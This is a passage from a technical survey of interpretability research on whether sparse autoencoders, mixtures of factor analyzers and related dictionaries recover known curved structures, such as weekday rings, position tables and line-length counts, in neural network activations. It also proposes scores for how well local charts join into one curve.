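The curves mostly occupy three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku. GPT-2's weak result fits its poor performance at predicting breaks. Its four sizes predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of them correctly, while the 410-million-parameter Pythia predicted 64 per cent.

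These curves are less secure references than Haiku's. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so nobody has shown that the open models use them. With a single maximum width, the characters remaining are also almost always 150 minus the count, so the curve could represent either quantity. Repeating the measurement with many widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would separate the two quantities.

The curve makes one turn in its first two dimensions about every 155 characters, so the beginning and end of a line may lie close together in those dimensions. A tester has to check that the two ends are apart in the full space before treating the curve as open.

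### Long open curves as tests

The position table and the count curve test order much more severely than the days of the week do.

| | Weekday ring | GPT-2's position table | Characters in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Averaged activations | Weights | Averaged activations |
| Known points | 7 | 1,024 | 150 |
| Shape | Closed | Open | Open |
| Uncertainty about each point | Large in ordinary text | None at layer 0 | Individual activations vary by about five characters |
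| Evidence of use | Changing the plane changes answers | Attention weights favour nearby places | Changing six dimensions changes line breaks |

With so many points, a dictionary can use far fewer charts than points and still have several charts to connect in a row. Ten charts can form a line in 1,814,400 orders, ignoring direction, compared with 360 for the seven days, so the right order is very unlikely to arise by chance.

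An open curve can also help detect a method that always closes its loops. Such a method would pass tests on weekdays, months and Fourier circles, but it would wrongly connect the last chart to the first on an open curve. For the GPT-2 table, the tester should leave out positions 0 and 1,023 and score the first hundred positions separately. Extra charts in the first hundred may be correct, because the points are further apart and partly occupy other dimensions.

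GPT-2's position table is the better first test because the correct answer is known exactly. But GPT-2 only looks up a position, whereas Haiku computes its count from the lengths of many tokens. Each of the main counting heads in Haiku's first layer contributes along an almost straight line, and only their sum is strongly curved. A dictionary that succeeds on the table might therefore still fail to recover a curve that a network assembles from several parts.

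### Models without a position table

Most newer language models have no position table to test. Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 all use *rotary position embeddings*, which add nothing to the activation. Each attention head rotates pairs of coordinates in the two vectors it compares, by angles proportional to the tokens' positions. The two rotations partly cancel in the inner product, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, uses ALiBi, which also works inside attention.

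These models still develop some information about absolute position. In Llama 2, Song and Zhong found almost none at layer 0, where their ratio is 0.03 to 0.04, and more at layer 1, where it is 0.06 to 0.22, depending on the text. A single direction contains more than 99 per cent of the squared size of the position vectors at layer 1. The curve may be nearly straight, or a few extreme positions may dominate the measurement. Either way, a single rank-1 chart would explain almost everything, so Llama 2's position curve is a poor test of joining charts.

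BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, has a learned table, and its curve is more complicated than GPT-2's. The curve's stable rank at layer 0 is 9.19, so the largest direction contains only 11 per cent of the total. It could be a harder second test with an exact answer.

The character count is the more useful curve for current models because it appears in several models with rotary embeddings. It is weak in GPT-2, so a tester who wants both a position table and a clear count curve has to use two models.

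## Dictionaries fitted to the activations of trained models

Researchers have examined how dictionaries represent some of the known curves in trained models, mostly by counting the pieces a dictionary uses for each curve and checking what each piece responds to.

### Weekdays and years in Llama

After their synthetic tests, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 sparse autoencoders on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. The autoencoders are of five types, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard type penalizes the sum of the coefficients. TopK, which was also used in the synthetic tests, limits the number of active latents for each input, and BatchTopK applies this limit across a whole batch. JumpReLU removes coefficients below a learned threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries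 of increasing size. Each autoencoder has 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis covers only the 16 autoencoders that explain more than 85 per cent of the variance.

The curves came from activations at the last token of template sentences. The 420 weekday prompts combined a day with a time, and the 199 year prompts began "The date is". Other sets covered temperatures, ages and colours.

For each set, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time, as in their synthetic benchmark, and measured how well the chosen latents rebuilt the activations. Averaged over all sets and autoencoder types, explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents well exceeded the dimension of the curve's span. They conclude that the autoencoders dilute the curves, spreading each over many partly redundant latents.

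Some of the excess may come from the prompts. In Llama, unlike in the synthetic data, nobody can isolate one object's contribution, so the target presumably includes everything else that varies between the prompts. The weekday set has 60 prompts for each day, and Gupta and colleagues found that the time of day moves Llama's activations almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. An autoencoder that rebuilt the ring with four latents would still need more to represent the time of day. The average also combines rings and lines with a curved surface for colours, so it doesn't show how poor the result is for the weekday ring alone.

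The results for years show more clearly how the latents divide a curve. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most important latents of each autoencoder against the year. Each latent's activity rose and fell smoothly, and several latents were active for any one year. In most of the autoencoders, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

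A last-digit latent fires on about twenty separate stretches of a 199-year range, so it isn't local on the curve of years. But on a circle with a period of ten, like the one in the number helix, it covers a single arc. Ten last-digit latents and about twenty decade latents could identify any of the 199 years, which is far fewer than one latent per year. A test that requires every piece to cover one unbroken stretch of years would wrongly classify these latents as failures. This is another reason to score circles with different periods separately.

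For the weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space of the first three principal components, passed each point through an autoencoder, and coloured it by its most active latent. The points formed a patchwork of regions for individual days. In TopK autoencoders the regions were sectors around a centre, while standard autoencoders separated them with straight boundaries. Because the boundaries depend partly on the type of autoencoder, they don't show where Llama's own representation of one day ends and the next begins. The patchwork also doesn't show that the autoencoders broke up a continuous ring, since Llama may store the days as seven separate states.

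Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same study, gives an example from the temperature curve. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and another for extreme heat fires at the other end. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latents belong to the same scale.

Individual latents also vary between autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement when they matched the directions of different autoencoders, and only slightly more when they matched coefficients on random text. But the coefficients agreed closely on activations from a single curve. Some agreement is expected because all the autoencoders reconstruct the same points, but these results suggest that a test should score the recovered curve rather than look for particular latents.

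### Regrouping the latents

If an autoencoder spreads a curve over many latents, the next step is to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between two latents:

- the cosine between their directions
- the probability that one fires when the other does (conditional co-firing)
- the correlation between their coefficients
- how much more often they fire together than chance predicts
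- their coupling in an Ising model

They used labelled examples to choose the three most important latents for each of three concepts: weekdays, colours and temperature. A good measure should rate latents from the same concept as similar and latents from different concepts as dissimilar. Ising couplings and conditional co-firing did this most clearly. The cosine and the correlation between coefficients did not recover the groups.

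The success of conditional co-firing is consistent with dilution, because this measure would separate the latents of a shattered curve. But the comparison involves only nine latents, and only nine of their 36 pairs share a concept. Weekdays, colours and temperature are also easy to tell apart. Separating weekdays from months would be a harder test, because they often occur in the same sentences.

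Engels and colleagues used the cosine to find rings of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral. Their success is compatible with the failure of the cosine, because the cosine works only when latents that share a curve point in similar directions. They also needed only a few of their groups to contain a ring, because they inspected the groups by eye.

Once the right latents are grouped together, the shape still has to be recovered from them. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of doing this for weekdays and colours, again with three latents per concept. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three directions gave a more faithful picture than partial reconstructions from the coefficients or the coefficients themselves. The autoencoder had therefore found roughly the right subspace, but the projection gets its shape from Llama's activations and would show a ring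 even if the coefficients described one badly. Similarly, checking only the directions of the charts in a chart-based dictionary would not show whether their coordinates describe the shape well.

Bhalla and colleagues then grouped latents without using labels by applying the Ising method to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents. They report that it recovered the known concepts of temperature, colours and political bias, along with a new scale for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. None of these is a closed curve, so they don't show whether the method can reassemble a ring. Bhalla and colleagues describe such regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts obscure which latents fire together.

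### Neighbouring regions with a shared theme

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) gives each region a centre in activation space, so neighbouring regions can be identified without any regrouping. Shafran and colleagues tested whether these neighbours have related meanings. For each of 670 regions from their 8,000-region MFAs, they found the three regions with the closest centres. They collected typical texts for all four regions and asked GPT-5-mini how many of the three neighbours shared the first region's theme.

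At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61 per cent of cases, at least two did in 36 per cent, and all three did in 20 per cent, so on average 1.17 of the three neighbours (39 per cent) shared it. In one example, separate regions for feelings such as happiness and surprise form a larger neighbourhood for emotions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept often extends over several regions, as one would expect if flat pieces covered a curved object.

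But a shared theme is much weaker evidence than correct order along a curve. Suppose an MFA has one region for each day of the week. All seven regions share the theme "day of the week", so the MFA would get a perfect score on a test of theme whichever of the 360 possible rings they formed. It would get that score even if the nearest neighbours of Monday's region were Thursday's and Saturday's, which a test of order would count as two errors.

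The theme test also can't show that two regions meet. Their centres may be the closest available and still have a wide gap between them, or the regions may lie side by side because they contain the same days in different kinds of sentence. A chain of neighbours can also drift from one theme to another, even when every step looks reasonable. Themes such as emotions have no agreed order to check a dictionary against. The result is still useful as a preliminary check, because an MFA whose neighbouring regions were unrelated could hardly form an atlas.

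### What the centres miss

An atlas also needs coordinates inside each chart. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks to test what these coordinates contribute, both from a benchmark for finding where a model represents a given variable. In RAVEL, the variable is a property of a named entity, such as a city's continent, and in MCQA it is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice list. For both tasks, researchers select parts of an activation, replace them, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

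Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's training examples and learned which centres and local directions to replace. For Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the selection using only the centres.

| Variable in Gemma 2 2B | Centres and local directions | Centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7% | 86% |
| Language | 64.0% | 64% |
| Country | 60.0% | 59% |
| Position of the correct answer | 80.2% | 39% |

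The centres were enough for the three properties of entities, but leaving out the local directions halved the score for the position of the correct answer. An activation's region therefore identifies some variables, while others depend on where the activation lies within the region.

The known curves probably divide in a similar way. Seven regions can represent the seven days by their centres alone, so the weekday ring hardly tests local coordinates. A curve of 150 character counts covered by ten charts is a stronger test, because the centres can distinguish only ten stretches of the curve and the local coordinates must distinguish the counts within each stretch. But RAVEL and MCQA don't involve curves. Even a high score with local directions doesn't show that the coordinates of neighbouring charts agree where the charts meet.

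Shafran and colleagues also asked graduate students to judge the local coordinates. For a given activation, the students compared the texts in the same region whose coordinates were closest to it with those whose coordinates were furthest away. They counted the coordinates as interpretable if the closest texts shared a concept that the others lacked. By this standard and a similar one for the centres, interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of the MFA decompositions on average, compared with 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. These percentages weight each part by its length, so a long centre can outweigh a short, uninterpretable displacement.

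In Shafran and colleagues' examples, the local directions are meaningful, but they mostly separate kinds of text rather than give positions along a curve. One region of Llama's activations, for instance, centres on the word "National", and its directions distinguish sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

### One block for a ring of orientations

The clearest case of a dictionary recovering a whole known ring comes from the vision network InceptionV1, which has neurons that respond to curved lines at particular orientations. Cammarata and colleagues described these neurons in 2020, and Gorton later found more curve detectors with sparse autoencoders. Fel and colleagues used the same family of shapes to test a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). The experimenter draws each curved line and so knows its exact orientation, and the orientations form a closed ring from 0 to 360 degrees.

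Each neuron covers a narrow range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. The autoencoder's latents fill most of the gaps, but each latent still covers only a narrow range. In a Grassmannian BSF, a single 16-dimensional block was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole ring as one connected object.

Fel and colleagues then examined the ring's shape by splitting the block's contribution into waves, or harmonics. The first harmonic goes once around a circle as the line turns through 360 degrees. The second goes around twice, so it has the same value for a line and the same line turned by 180 degrees. The third goes around three times. These three harmonics account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance in the block's contribution.

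A sum of enough waves can reproduce any closed curve, including one distorted by noise, so higher harmonics prove little by themselves. Fel and colleagues therefore made a null baseline by keeping the first harmonic of the network's response, replacing the rest with random noise of equal total variance, and passing the result through the same block. They also tried the first harmonic with no noise.

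| Percentage of variance by harmonic | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic without noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First harmonic with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Noise put 0.04 per cent of the variance into each higher harmonic, less than a three-hundredth of what the block had in the second and third. The block was active at every orientation, so its contribution was a linear function of its input and could not have created these harmonics. They must come from InceptionV1.

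The same figures show that the block returns a somewhat rounder ring than the one in the network. The second harmonic has 59 per cent as much variance as the first in the network's response, but only 31 per cent in the block. A test that checked only whether one block covers all orientations would miss this distortion.

The harmonics also affect how large a block has to be. If each harmonic has its own plane, the first three need six dimensions, and a two-dimensional block could capture at most 59 per cent of this block's variance. The stable rank can understate the number of dimensions needed. If each harmonic traces a round circle and all the planes are perpendicular, the largest single direction contains 29.5 per cent of the variance, so the stable rank is only 3.4. Fel and colleagues report an average stable rank between two and four for blocks in DINOv3, a newer vision model, even when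 each block had 16 dimensions. This result doesn't show that three-dimensional blocks can hold every curve.

With the whole ring in one block, there are no charts to join. The ring of orientations would still be a good test of joining, because Fel and colleagues sampled it at 1,800 angles in their baseline experiment, while the weekday ring has only seven points. A tester could fit rank-1 charts to the network's responses and check whether the charts connect in order of angle and close after a full turn.

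Fel and colleagues also tested DINOv3 on a cyclic quantity, the sun's direction, by rendering twelve 3D models with the sun moving around them. They found a block whose norm followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun. The norm measures how strongly a block is active, so this is evidence that the block detects light, but not that it represents the sun's direction as a ring.

### Curves described by equations

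A dictionary can also describe a curve by an equation that its points satisfy. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, do this with latents that multiply two linear measurements of an activation:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

Here l and r are learned directions. If both equal an axis u, the latent gives the square of the position along u. Adding the latent for a perpendicular axis v gives (u · x)² + (v · x)², which is constant along a circle around the origin. Combinations of such latents can also describe ellipses, cones and other quadratic shapes. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in the activation instead of the activation itself.

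Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They combined latents that interact strongly, used the weights to find the three most important dimensions of each combination, and projected activations onto them. One projection showed the first digits of years arranged in a circle centred away from the origin. They inspected about 50 candidates by eye, found some nonlinear structure in roughly half, and showed the most interesting.

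The circle is promising, but Dooms and Gauderis did not compare it with a separately measured curve or intervene on the model. Their latents also cannot distinguish opposite points on a ring centred at the origin, because changing x to −x reverses the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged. An off-centre circle mostly avoids this ambiguity. Even then, the equation identifies the curve but does not directly give a coordinate along it, so these autoencoders are an alternative to charts.

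### Which curves have been tried

Results exist for these pairings of known curves and dictionaries in trained models:

| Known curve | Model | Dictionary | What it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B | Sparse autoencoders | Rings, after Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine |
| Days | Llama 3.1 8B | Five types of sparse autoencoder | Latents for individual days |
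| Years | Llama 3.1 8B | Five types of sparse autoencoder | Latents for last digits and decades |
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sparse dictionary of single directions | Ten features with overlapping stretches |
| Orientation of curved lines | InceptionV1 | Sparse autoencoder | Many latents, each with a slice of the ring |
| Orientation of curved lines | InceptionV1 | BSF | One block for the whole ring |

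None of these results measures how well local charts join along a calendar, number, modular-addition or position curve. The Haiku features come closest to an atlas, because neighbouring features overlap and their order along the line is visible, but each is a single direction without a centre or local coordinates. The MFA results use charts with centres and coordinates, but they concern themes and task variables rather than known curves.

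Bhalla and colleagues also fitted an MFA to layer 19 of Llama, the layer where they had measured the weekdays and years. It explained about 55 per cent of the variance, and they included it only to compare architectures. The unexplained 45 per cent could easily contain the whole weekday ring, so a tester would have to check that the MFA reconstructs the ring before examining how its charts connect.

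The twelve MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained are publicly available and could provide a first test. The Llama ones cover layers 8 and 22, so a tester would need to measure the curves again at one of those layers. These MFAs could show how ordinary training divides a known curve among regions, but they have rank 10, and testing whether flat pieces join would require a new MFA with rank 1.

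## Scoring whether the charts form one coherent curve

Fitting rank-1 charts to a known curve produces centres, directions and responsibilities, but not the order of the charts. After training, a tester has to work out how the charts connect and compare the result with the known order. A dictionary can cover every weekday but link the days in the wrong order, or link them correctly but also accept activations far from the ring, so coverage, order and acceptance of off-ring activations need separate scores.

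### Four dictionaries for the same seven days

Suppose the average activations for the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and compare four dictionaries:

- One plane: a single chart with two directions, centred on the middle of the ring.
- Seven single-day charts: each has its centre on one day and covers only activations close to it.
- Four arcs with correct joins: rank-1 charts for Monday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Friday, Friday to Sunday, and Sunday to Monday, so that neighbouring charts share a day.
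- Four arcs with wrong joins: the same charts, but with links that run from chart 1 to 3, then to 2, 4 and back to 1. One link treats the Wednesday end of chart 1 as the Sunday end of chart 3, and another treats the Wednesday end of chart 2 as the Sunday end of chart 4.

The first two dictionaries reproduce the averages exactly. The other two explain 96.8 per cent of the variance, if the better-fitting chart rebuilds each shared day. These two have identical charts, so no reconstruction score can separate them. Charts could easily be joined wrongly in practice, because the joins often come from a separate step. Coomans and colleagues, for example, keep their trained charts fixed while they look for overlaps.

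### Coverage, and silence off the curve

A dictionary can score well on average and still fail to represent one day. If it rebuilds six days of the week exactly and puts the seventh at the centre of the ring, it still explains 86 per cent of the variance. Schonscheck, Chen and Lai (2019), in *Chart Auto-Encoders for Manifold Structured Data*, therefore judge an autoencoder by its largest error, calling it ε-faithful if it rebuilds every point of the curve to within a distance ε.

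A small enough ε can even rule out a latent space of the wrong shape. Schonscheck and colleagues prove that an autoencoder whose latent space is a single interval can't represent a closed curve with an error below the curve's *reach*, which for a circle is the radius. For a unit circle, any continuous encoder to an interval gives some pair of opposite points the same coordinate. The decoder then maps both to the same point, and since they are 2 apart, at least one has an error of 1 or more.

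But the proof requires a continuous encoder, and a dictionary that switches abruptly between charts doesn't have one. The seven single-day charts have a maximum error of zero without forming a ring. For such dictionaries, the maximum error only measures coverage:

coverage = share of known points that an applicable chart rebuilds to within ε

For the days, ε can be 0.43, half the distance between neighbouring days, because a rebuilt point within that distance of the true point is always closest to the correct day. All four dictionaries cover all seven days.

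Silence, the opposite requirement, means that the dictionary rejects points where no real activation lies. The tester picks such points as decoys and counts how many the dictionary rejects. A chart accepts a decoy if it rebuilds the decoy to within ε at a coordinate inside the range it uses for real activations. At the centre of the ring, the plane accepts and the other three dictionaries reject. This proposed score depends on choosing fair decoys. In the cone that Engels and colleagues found, weakly expressed days lie closer to the middle, so a point at half the radius may be a real activation. The gaps between neighbouring days are also unsuitable, because researchers disagree about whether anything belongs there.

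### The order of the charts

To find the order, we can draw a graph with one node per chart and a link wherever two charts share activations. With responsibilities r_a and r_b, the overlap between charts a and b is

O_ab = share of activations on the curve for which r_a and r_b both exceed τ

where τ might be 0.1. For a ring, the links should form a cycle, and for an open helix they should form a path with two ends. The tester should vary τ and check that the graph stays the same over a reasonable range.

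The reference shape has to come from the activations, because a model can represent a quantity with two ends as a closed curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a small video model on a car trying to escape from a valley. The car's position runs from a wall at one end to a goal at the other, but the activations formed a loop. The wall and the goal both look distinctive, and their activations were next to each other.

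The *nerve theorem* from topology gives conditions under which the overlaps between charts determine the overall shape of the curve. The nerve of a set of charts has a point for each chart, an edge for each overlapping pair, a filled triangle for each three charts with a common region, and so on. If the charts are open regions that cover the curve, and every non-empty intersection of them is contractible (for arcs, a single unbroken stretch), then the nerve has the same number of pieces and loops as the curve. If no activation belongs to more than two charts, the nerve is the overlap graph.

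Two long arcs can break this condition. Schonscheck and colleagues describe a circle covered by two charts, each slightly longer than a semicircle. The charts overlap at both ends, so their intersection has two pieces. Their nerve is a single edge, which would suggest an open line even though the charts describe the circle correctly.

With more long arcs, the nerve can resemble a sphere. If four open arcs of 270 degrees have their centres 90 degrees apart, any three share a stretch of the circle but all four have no point in common, so the nerve is a hollow tetrahedron. *Nerve complexes of circular arcs* (2014) proves that the nerve of arcs on a circle always has the shape of a point, an odd-dimensional sphere (a circle is the one-dimensional case), or one or more spheres of the same even dimension joined at a point. Arcs shorter than half the circle satisfy the nerve theorem's condition,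 because two of them can't meet at both ends.

Counting loops is not enough to check the order, because both four-arc dictionaries have one loop and therefore the same topology. The tester also has to compare each link with the known neighbours. All four links are correct in one dictionary, but only two in the other.

Four charts are also too few for a convincing test of order. They can form only three different rings, so a random ring is correct one time in three.

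### Why a hard partition has no overlaps

If every activation belongs to exactly one chart, as with the seven single-day charts, O_ab is zero for every pair and the nerve is a set of isolated points. The distances between the charts' average activations still suggest an order for the days, but the dictionary has no rule for getting from one day to the next.

Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) can have the same problem even though their responsibilities are fractions. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and small differences in fit add up across them. If one chart's log-density is only 5 higher than another's, and the two are equally common, the first chart gets 99.3 per cent of the responsibility. Few activations may then count as shared, even at τ = 0.1.

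The Variational Atlas Autoencoders of Coomans and colleagues recover overlaps from a nearly hard partition. The part of their model that assigns images to charts, called the router, gives each chart c a probability q(c | x). To join charts a and b, they fit a Gaussian region in a's coordinates, called a *portal*, where the router gives a and b equal probability. The main term in the portal's loss is

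−½ (log q(a | x) + log q(b | x))

averaged over the portal, where x is the image that chart a decodes from a point in it. The loss is smallest when both probabilities are one half.

They also build a graph of the charts from the probabilities

P(b | a) = the average of q(b | x) over samples x generated by chart a

On handwritten digits, the graph strongly connects charts for 4 and 9 and hardly connects those for 2 and 0. The path from one chart to another is the one with the lowest total of −log P, which is the most probable sequence of charts.

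Their router isn't suitable for straight charts around a ring. It assigns an image to a chart based on how close the image's coordinates are to the centre of that chart's latent space, regardless of how well the chart reconstructs the image. On a ring, a straight chart is parallel to the one directly opposite, so each activation has coordinates of equal size in both, and the router would always score the two charts equally. MFA responsibilities avoid this tie because they also depend on the activation's distance from each chart's line.

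Generated samples can create false links too. A Gaussian chart extends along its tangent beyond the arc, so its samples can fall where no real activation lies, and the router still assigns them to a chart. A tester should therefore count a link only if real activations lie near the tie. If too few do, the tester can raise the router's temperature to make the assignments softer. Coomans and colleagues set it to 10 to make one of their plots readable.

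### Agreement where charts meet

Two linked charts should also agree on where an activation lies. Let g_a turn a coordinate in chart a into an activation, and let t_b give an activation's coordinate in chart b. The transition map from a to b is

ψ_ab(t) = t_b(g_a(t))

Converting a coordinate t from chart a to chart b and back should return t. Coomans and colleagues write this condition as ψ_ba(ψ_ab(t)) = t and measure the error as the average squared distance between the two sides, scaled so that a typical point's distance from the chart's centre is 1. They propose further training to reduce this error but don't report its value.

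The portal loss has a second term, which favours regions where the round trip preserves the distribution of points. This condition is weaker than requiring each point to return to where it started. For example, a round trip that reflects a portal about its centre leaves the portal's Gaussian unchanged but moves every point except the centre, so only the pointwise error detects the reflection.

The round trip is too strict a test for straight charts. If two unit directions meet at an angle δ, going to the other chart and back moves every coordinate towards the crossing point by a fraction sin² δ of its distance. This fraction is 95 per cent for the charts centred on Tuesday and Thursday, and still 7 per cent for 24 equal arcs. Correctly joined arcs would therefore fail, because the first chart discards the part of the activation that the second chart uses.

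The remedy is to compute both coordinates from the original activation. Roweis, Saul and Hinton, in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models*, used this idea to train mixtures of factor analyzers. Each chart converts its local coordinate into a shared coordinate, and two charts that both explain an activation should place it at the same position. For rank-1 charts, we can turn this into a score by fitting

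t_b(x) ≈ s · t_a(x) + o

on half of the shared activations, where s is 1 or −1 and o is an offset, and then reporting the error on the other half. Around Wednesday, the correctly joined charts pass this test even though their round trip fails, because a small step along the ring changes both coordinates by the same amount.

The averages alone don't provide enough data for this fit, because two neighbouring arcs share only one day and some offset always makes a single point agree. The tester needs activations that vary along the curve, or a denser curve such as the one for character counts.

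Around a ring, the signs s should multiply to 1. Reversing one chart changes the signs on both sides of it, so the product doesn't depend on the arbitrary direction of any chart. A product of −1 means at least one join is wrong. The offsets should add up to one full turn instead of cancelling. Both checks are proposals. Published definitions of an atlas usually require that going from chart a to b to c gives the same result as going directly from a to c, but we can test this only where three charts overlap.

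### Joining the local coordinates

Researchers worked out how to combine local coordinates into a shared one in the early 2000s. To line up the arbitrary directions of MFA charts, Roweis and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

Σ log p(x) − λ Σ KL(Q ‖ P)

P is the model's distribution over charts and the shared coordinate for an activation x. Q is the closest distribution in which the shared coordinate has a single peak and doesn't depend on the chart. If two charts place x at different positions, P has two peaks and Q can't match it. The KL divergence between P and Q measures this mismatch, and its weight λ is set to 1.

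With 64 charts and two shared coordinates, the method produced smooth maps of face images and of handwritten twos and threes. But training could get stuck in poor solutions, so it had to start from the output of another method, locally linear embedding.

Teh and Roweis, in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations*, join the charts after training instead. Chart k turns its local coordinate z_nk for activation n into a position L_k z_nk + l_k, and the responsibilities weight these positions:

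y_n = Σ_k r_nk (L_k z_nk + l_k)

They choose L_k and l_k so that each point keeps the same relation to its nearest neighbours as in the original data. A constraint on the mean and spread prevents the points from collapsing into one. The problem can be solved exactly, with no local optima, and its size depends on the number of charts, not the number of data points.

They tested this on a trefoil, a knotted closed curve. They fitted 30 rank-1 charts to 6,000 noisy points and aligned the charts in two dimensions, which produced a ring. This is the nearest classical precedent for testing charts on weekdays or Fourier circles.

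*Charting a Manifold* (Brand, 2002) also merges local linear patches by solving a convex problem in closed form. According to Teh and Roweis, its method centres a patch on every data point, so it is less useful for scoring a dictionary with only a few charts.

Alignment after training can't repair every chart. Roweis and colleagues show a case in which noise turned one chart at right angles to the curve. Rotating within that chart afterwards can't fix this, because its only direction points the wrong way. Training the charts and their alignment together encourages each chart to line up with its neighbours.

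The score may also credit the dictionary with structure that comes from the data. The method of Teh and Roweis uses each activation's neighbours in the original space, so it might arrange even poor charts in a ring. Good charts can also fail to form a ring when the activations are tightly clustered. If all ten nearest neighbours of a Monday activation are other Mondays, nothing connects the days, and the method can arrange them in any order. A tester should also align random charts and credit the dictionary only for doing better than those charts.

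### Comparing with the true coordinate

A joined coordinate has no natural starting point or direction, so a score should allow for any rotation and for a reversal. Let φ_v be the recovered angle for day v and θ_v the known angle. One suitable score is

C = the larger value, for s = 1 and s = −1, of |(1/n) Σ_v exp(i(φ_v − sθ_v))|

Each term is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the error. If all the errors are equal, the arrows point the same way and C is 1. Swapping two neighbouring days lowers C only to 0.89, so the tester should also report the order of the days. For an open curve, the tester can use the absolute value of a rank correlation instead of C.

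The correctly joined arcs score 1.00. The wrong joins give Wednesday and Sunday two positions each, about 158 degrees apart. C for the wrong joins is 0.56, averaged over the 11 pairings of a chart with a day it contains.

A correct order doesn't guarantee correct distances. Wurgaft and colleagues fit one curve to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and another to its output probabilities, then correlate distances along the first curve with distances along the second. For comparison, they use straight-line distances between the activations.

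| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

We can score a dictionary by replacing the activation curve with the shortest route through the charts and correlating the route lengths with known distances. Route lengths through the correctly joined arcs correlate at 1.00 with the number of days between each pair of days, compared with 0.35 for the wrongly joined arcs. But straight-line distances in the plane already correlate at 0.99 on an evenly spaced ring of seven. The score is much more informative for letters or ages, and we should always report the straight-line correlation alongside it.

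### Moving through the charts

All these scores measure geometry. A tester can also move an activation along a route through the charts and check whether the model's output changes in the right order.

Wurgaft and colleagues provide a procedure for scoring whether the charts form one coherent curve. They asked Llama questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They drew a smooth curve through the averages, then moved from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more probable than any of the answers.

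They measure how unnatural an output is by its distance from the curve of ordinary outputs. The distance between two lists of probabilities, p and q, is

d(p, q) = −log Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

The distance between identical lists is zero. A list that splits the probability evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 from a list that puts it all on Monday. The sum of these distances along a path is the path's *output energy*.

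| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A route through charts could be scored by how much of this improvement it achieves:

(E_line − E_charts) / (E_line − E_curve)

A weekday route with an energy of 0.50 would score 0.73. The tester should also list the most probable days along the route, since a route with a low total could still skip one day.

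This tests the dictionary only if it supplies the route without labels, because someone who knows the days can visit seven unconnected centres in calendar order and still get an ordered output. A smooth result at layer 28 also doesn't show that positions between the days mean anything, because Gupta and colleagues saw abrupt changes in an early layer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. These paths would be a useful second reference for charts because the search isn't designed to follow the activation curve.

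### Should one plane count as success?

The table applies the scores to the four dictionaries. "Adapted" means researchers published the measure for another purpose, and a proposal is a measure with no published trial. The last row lists the days on each dictionary's route, which doesn't require running a model.

| Score | One plane | Seven single-day charts | Four arcs, correct joins | Four arcs, wrong joins | Status |
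|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 96.8% | Published |
| Days covered | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Adapted |
| Rejects the ring's centre | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposal |
| Shape of the nerve | One point | Seven points | One loop | One loop | Published theorem, proposed use |
| Correct links | None needed | 0 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Proposal |
| Shared days with a single position | No shared days | No shared days | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Adapted |
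| Angle score C | 1.00 | Undefined | 1.00 | 0.56 | Proposal |
| Correlation of distances | 0.99 | Undefined | 1.00 | 0.35 | Adapted |
| Days between Monday and Thursday | None | No route | Tuesday, Wednesday | Sunday, then a jump to Wednesday | Adapted |

The plane has an angle score of 1.00 only because the tester converts its two coordinates into an angle. The dictionary provides only the plane, so the tester has to know already that the days lie on a circle within it.

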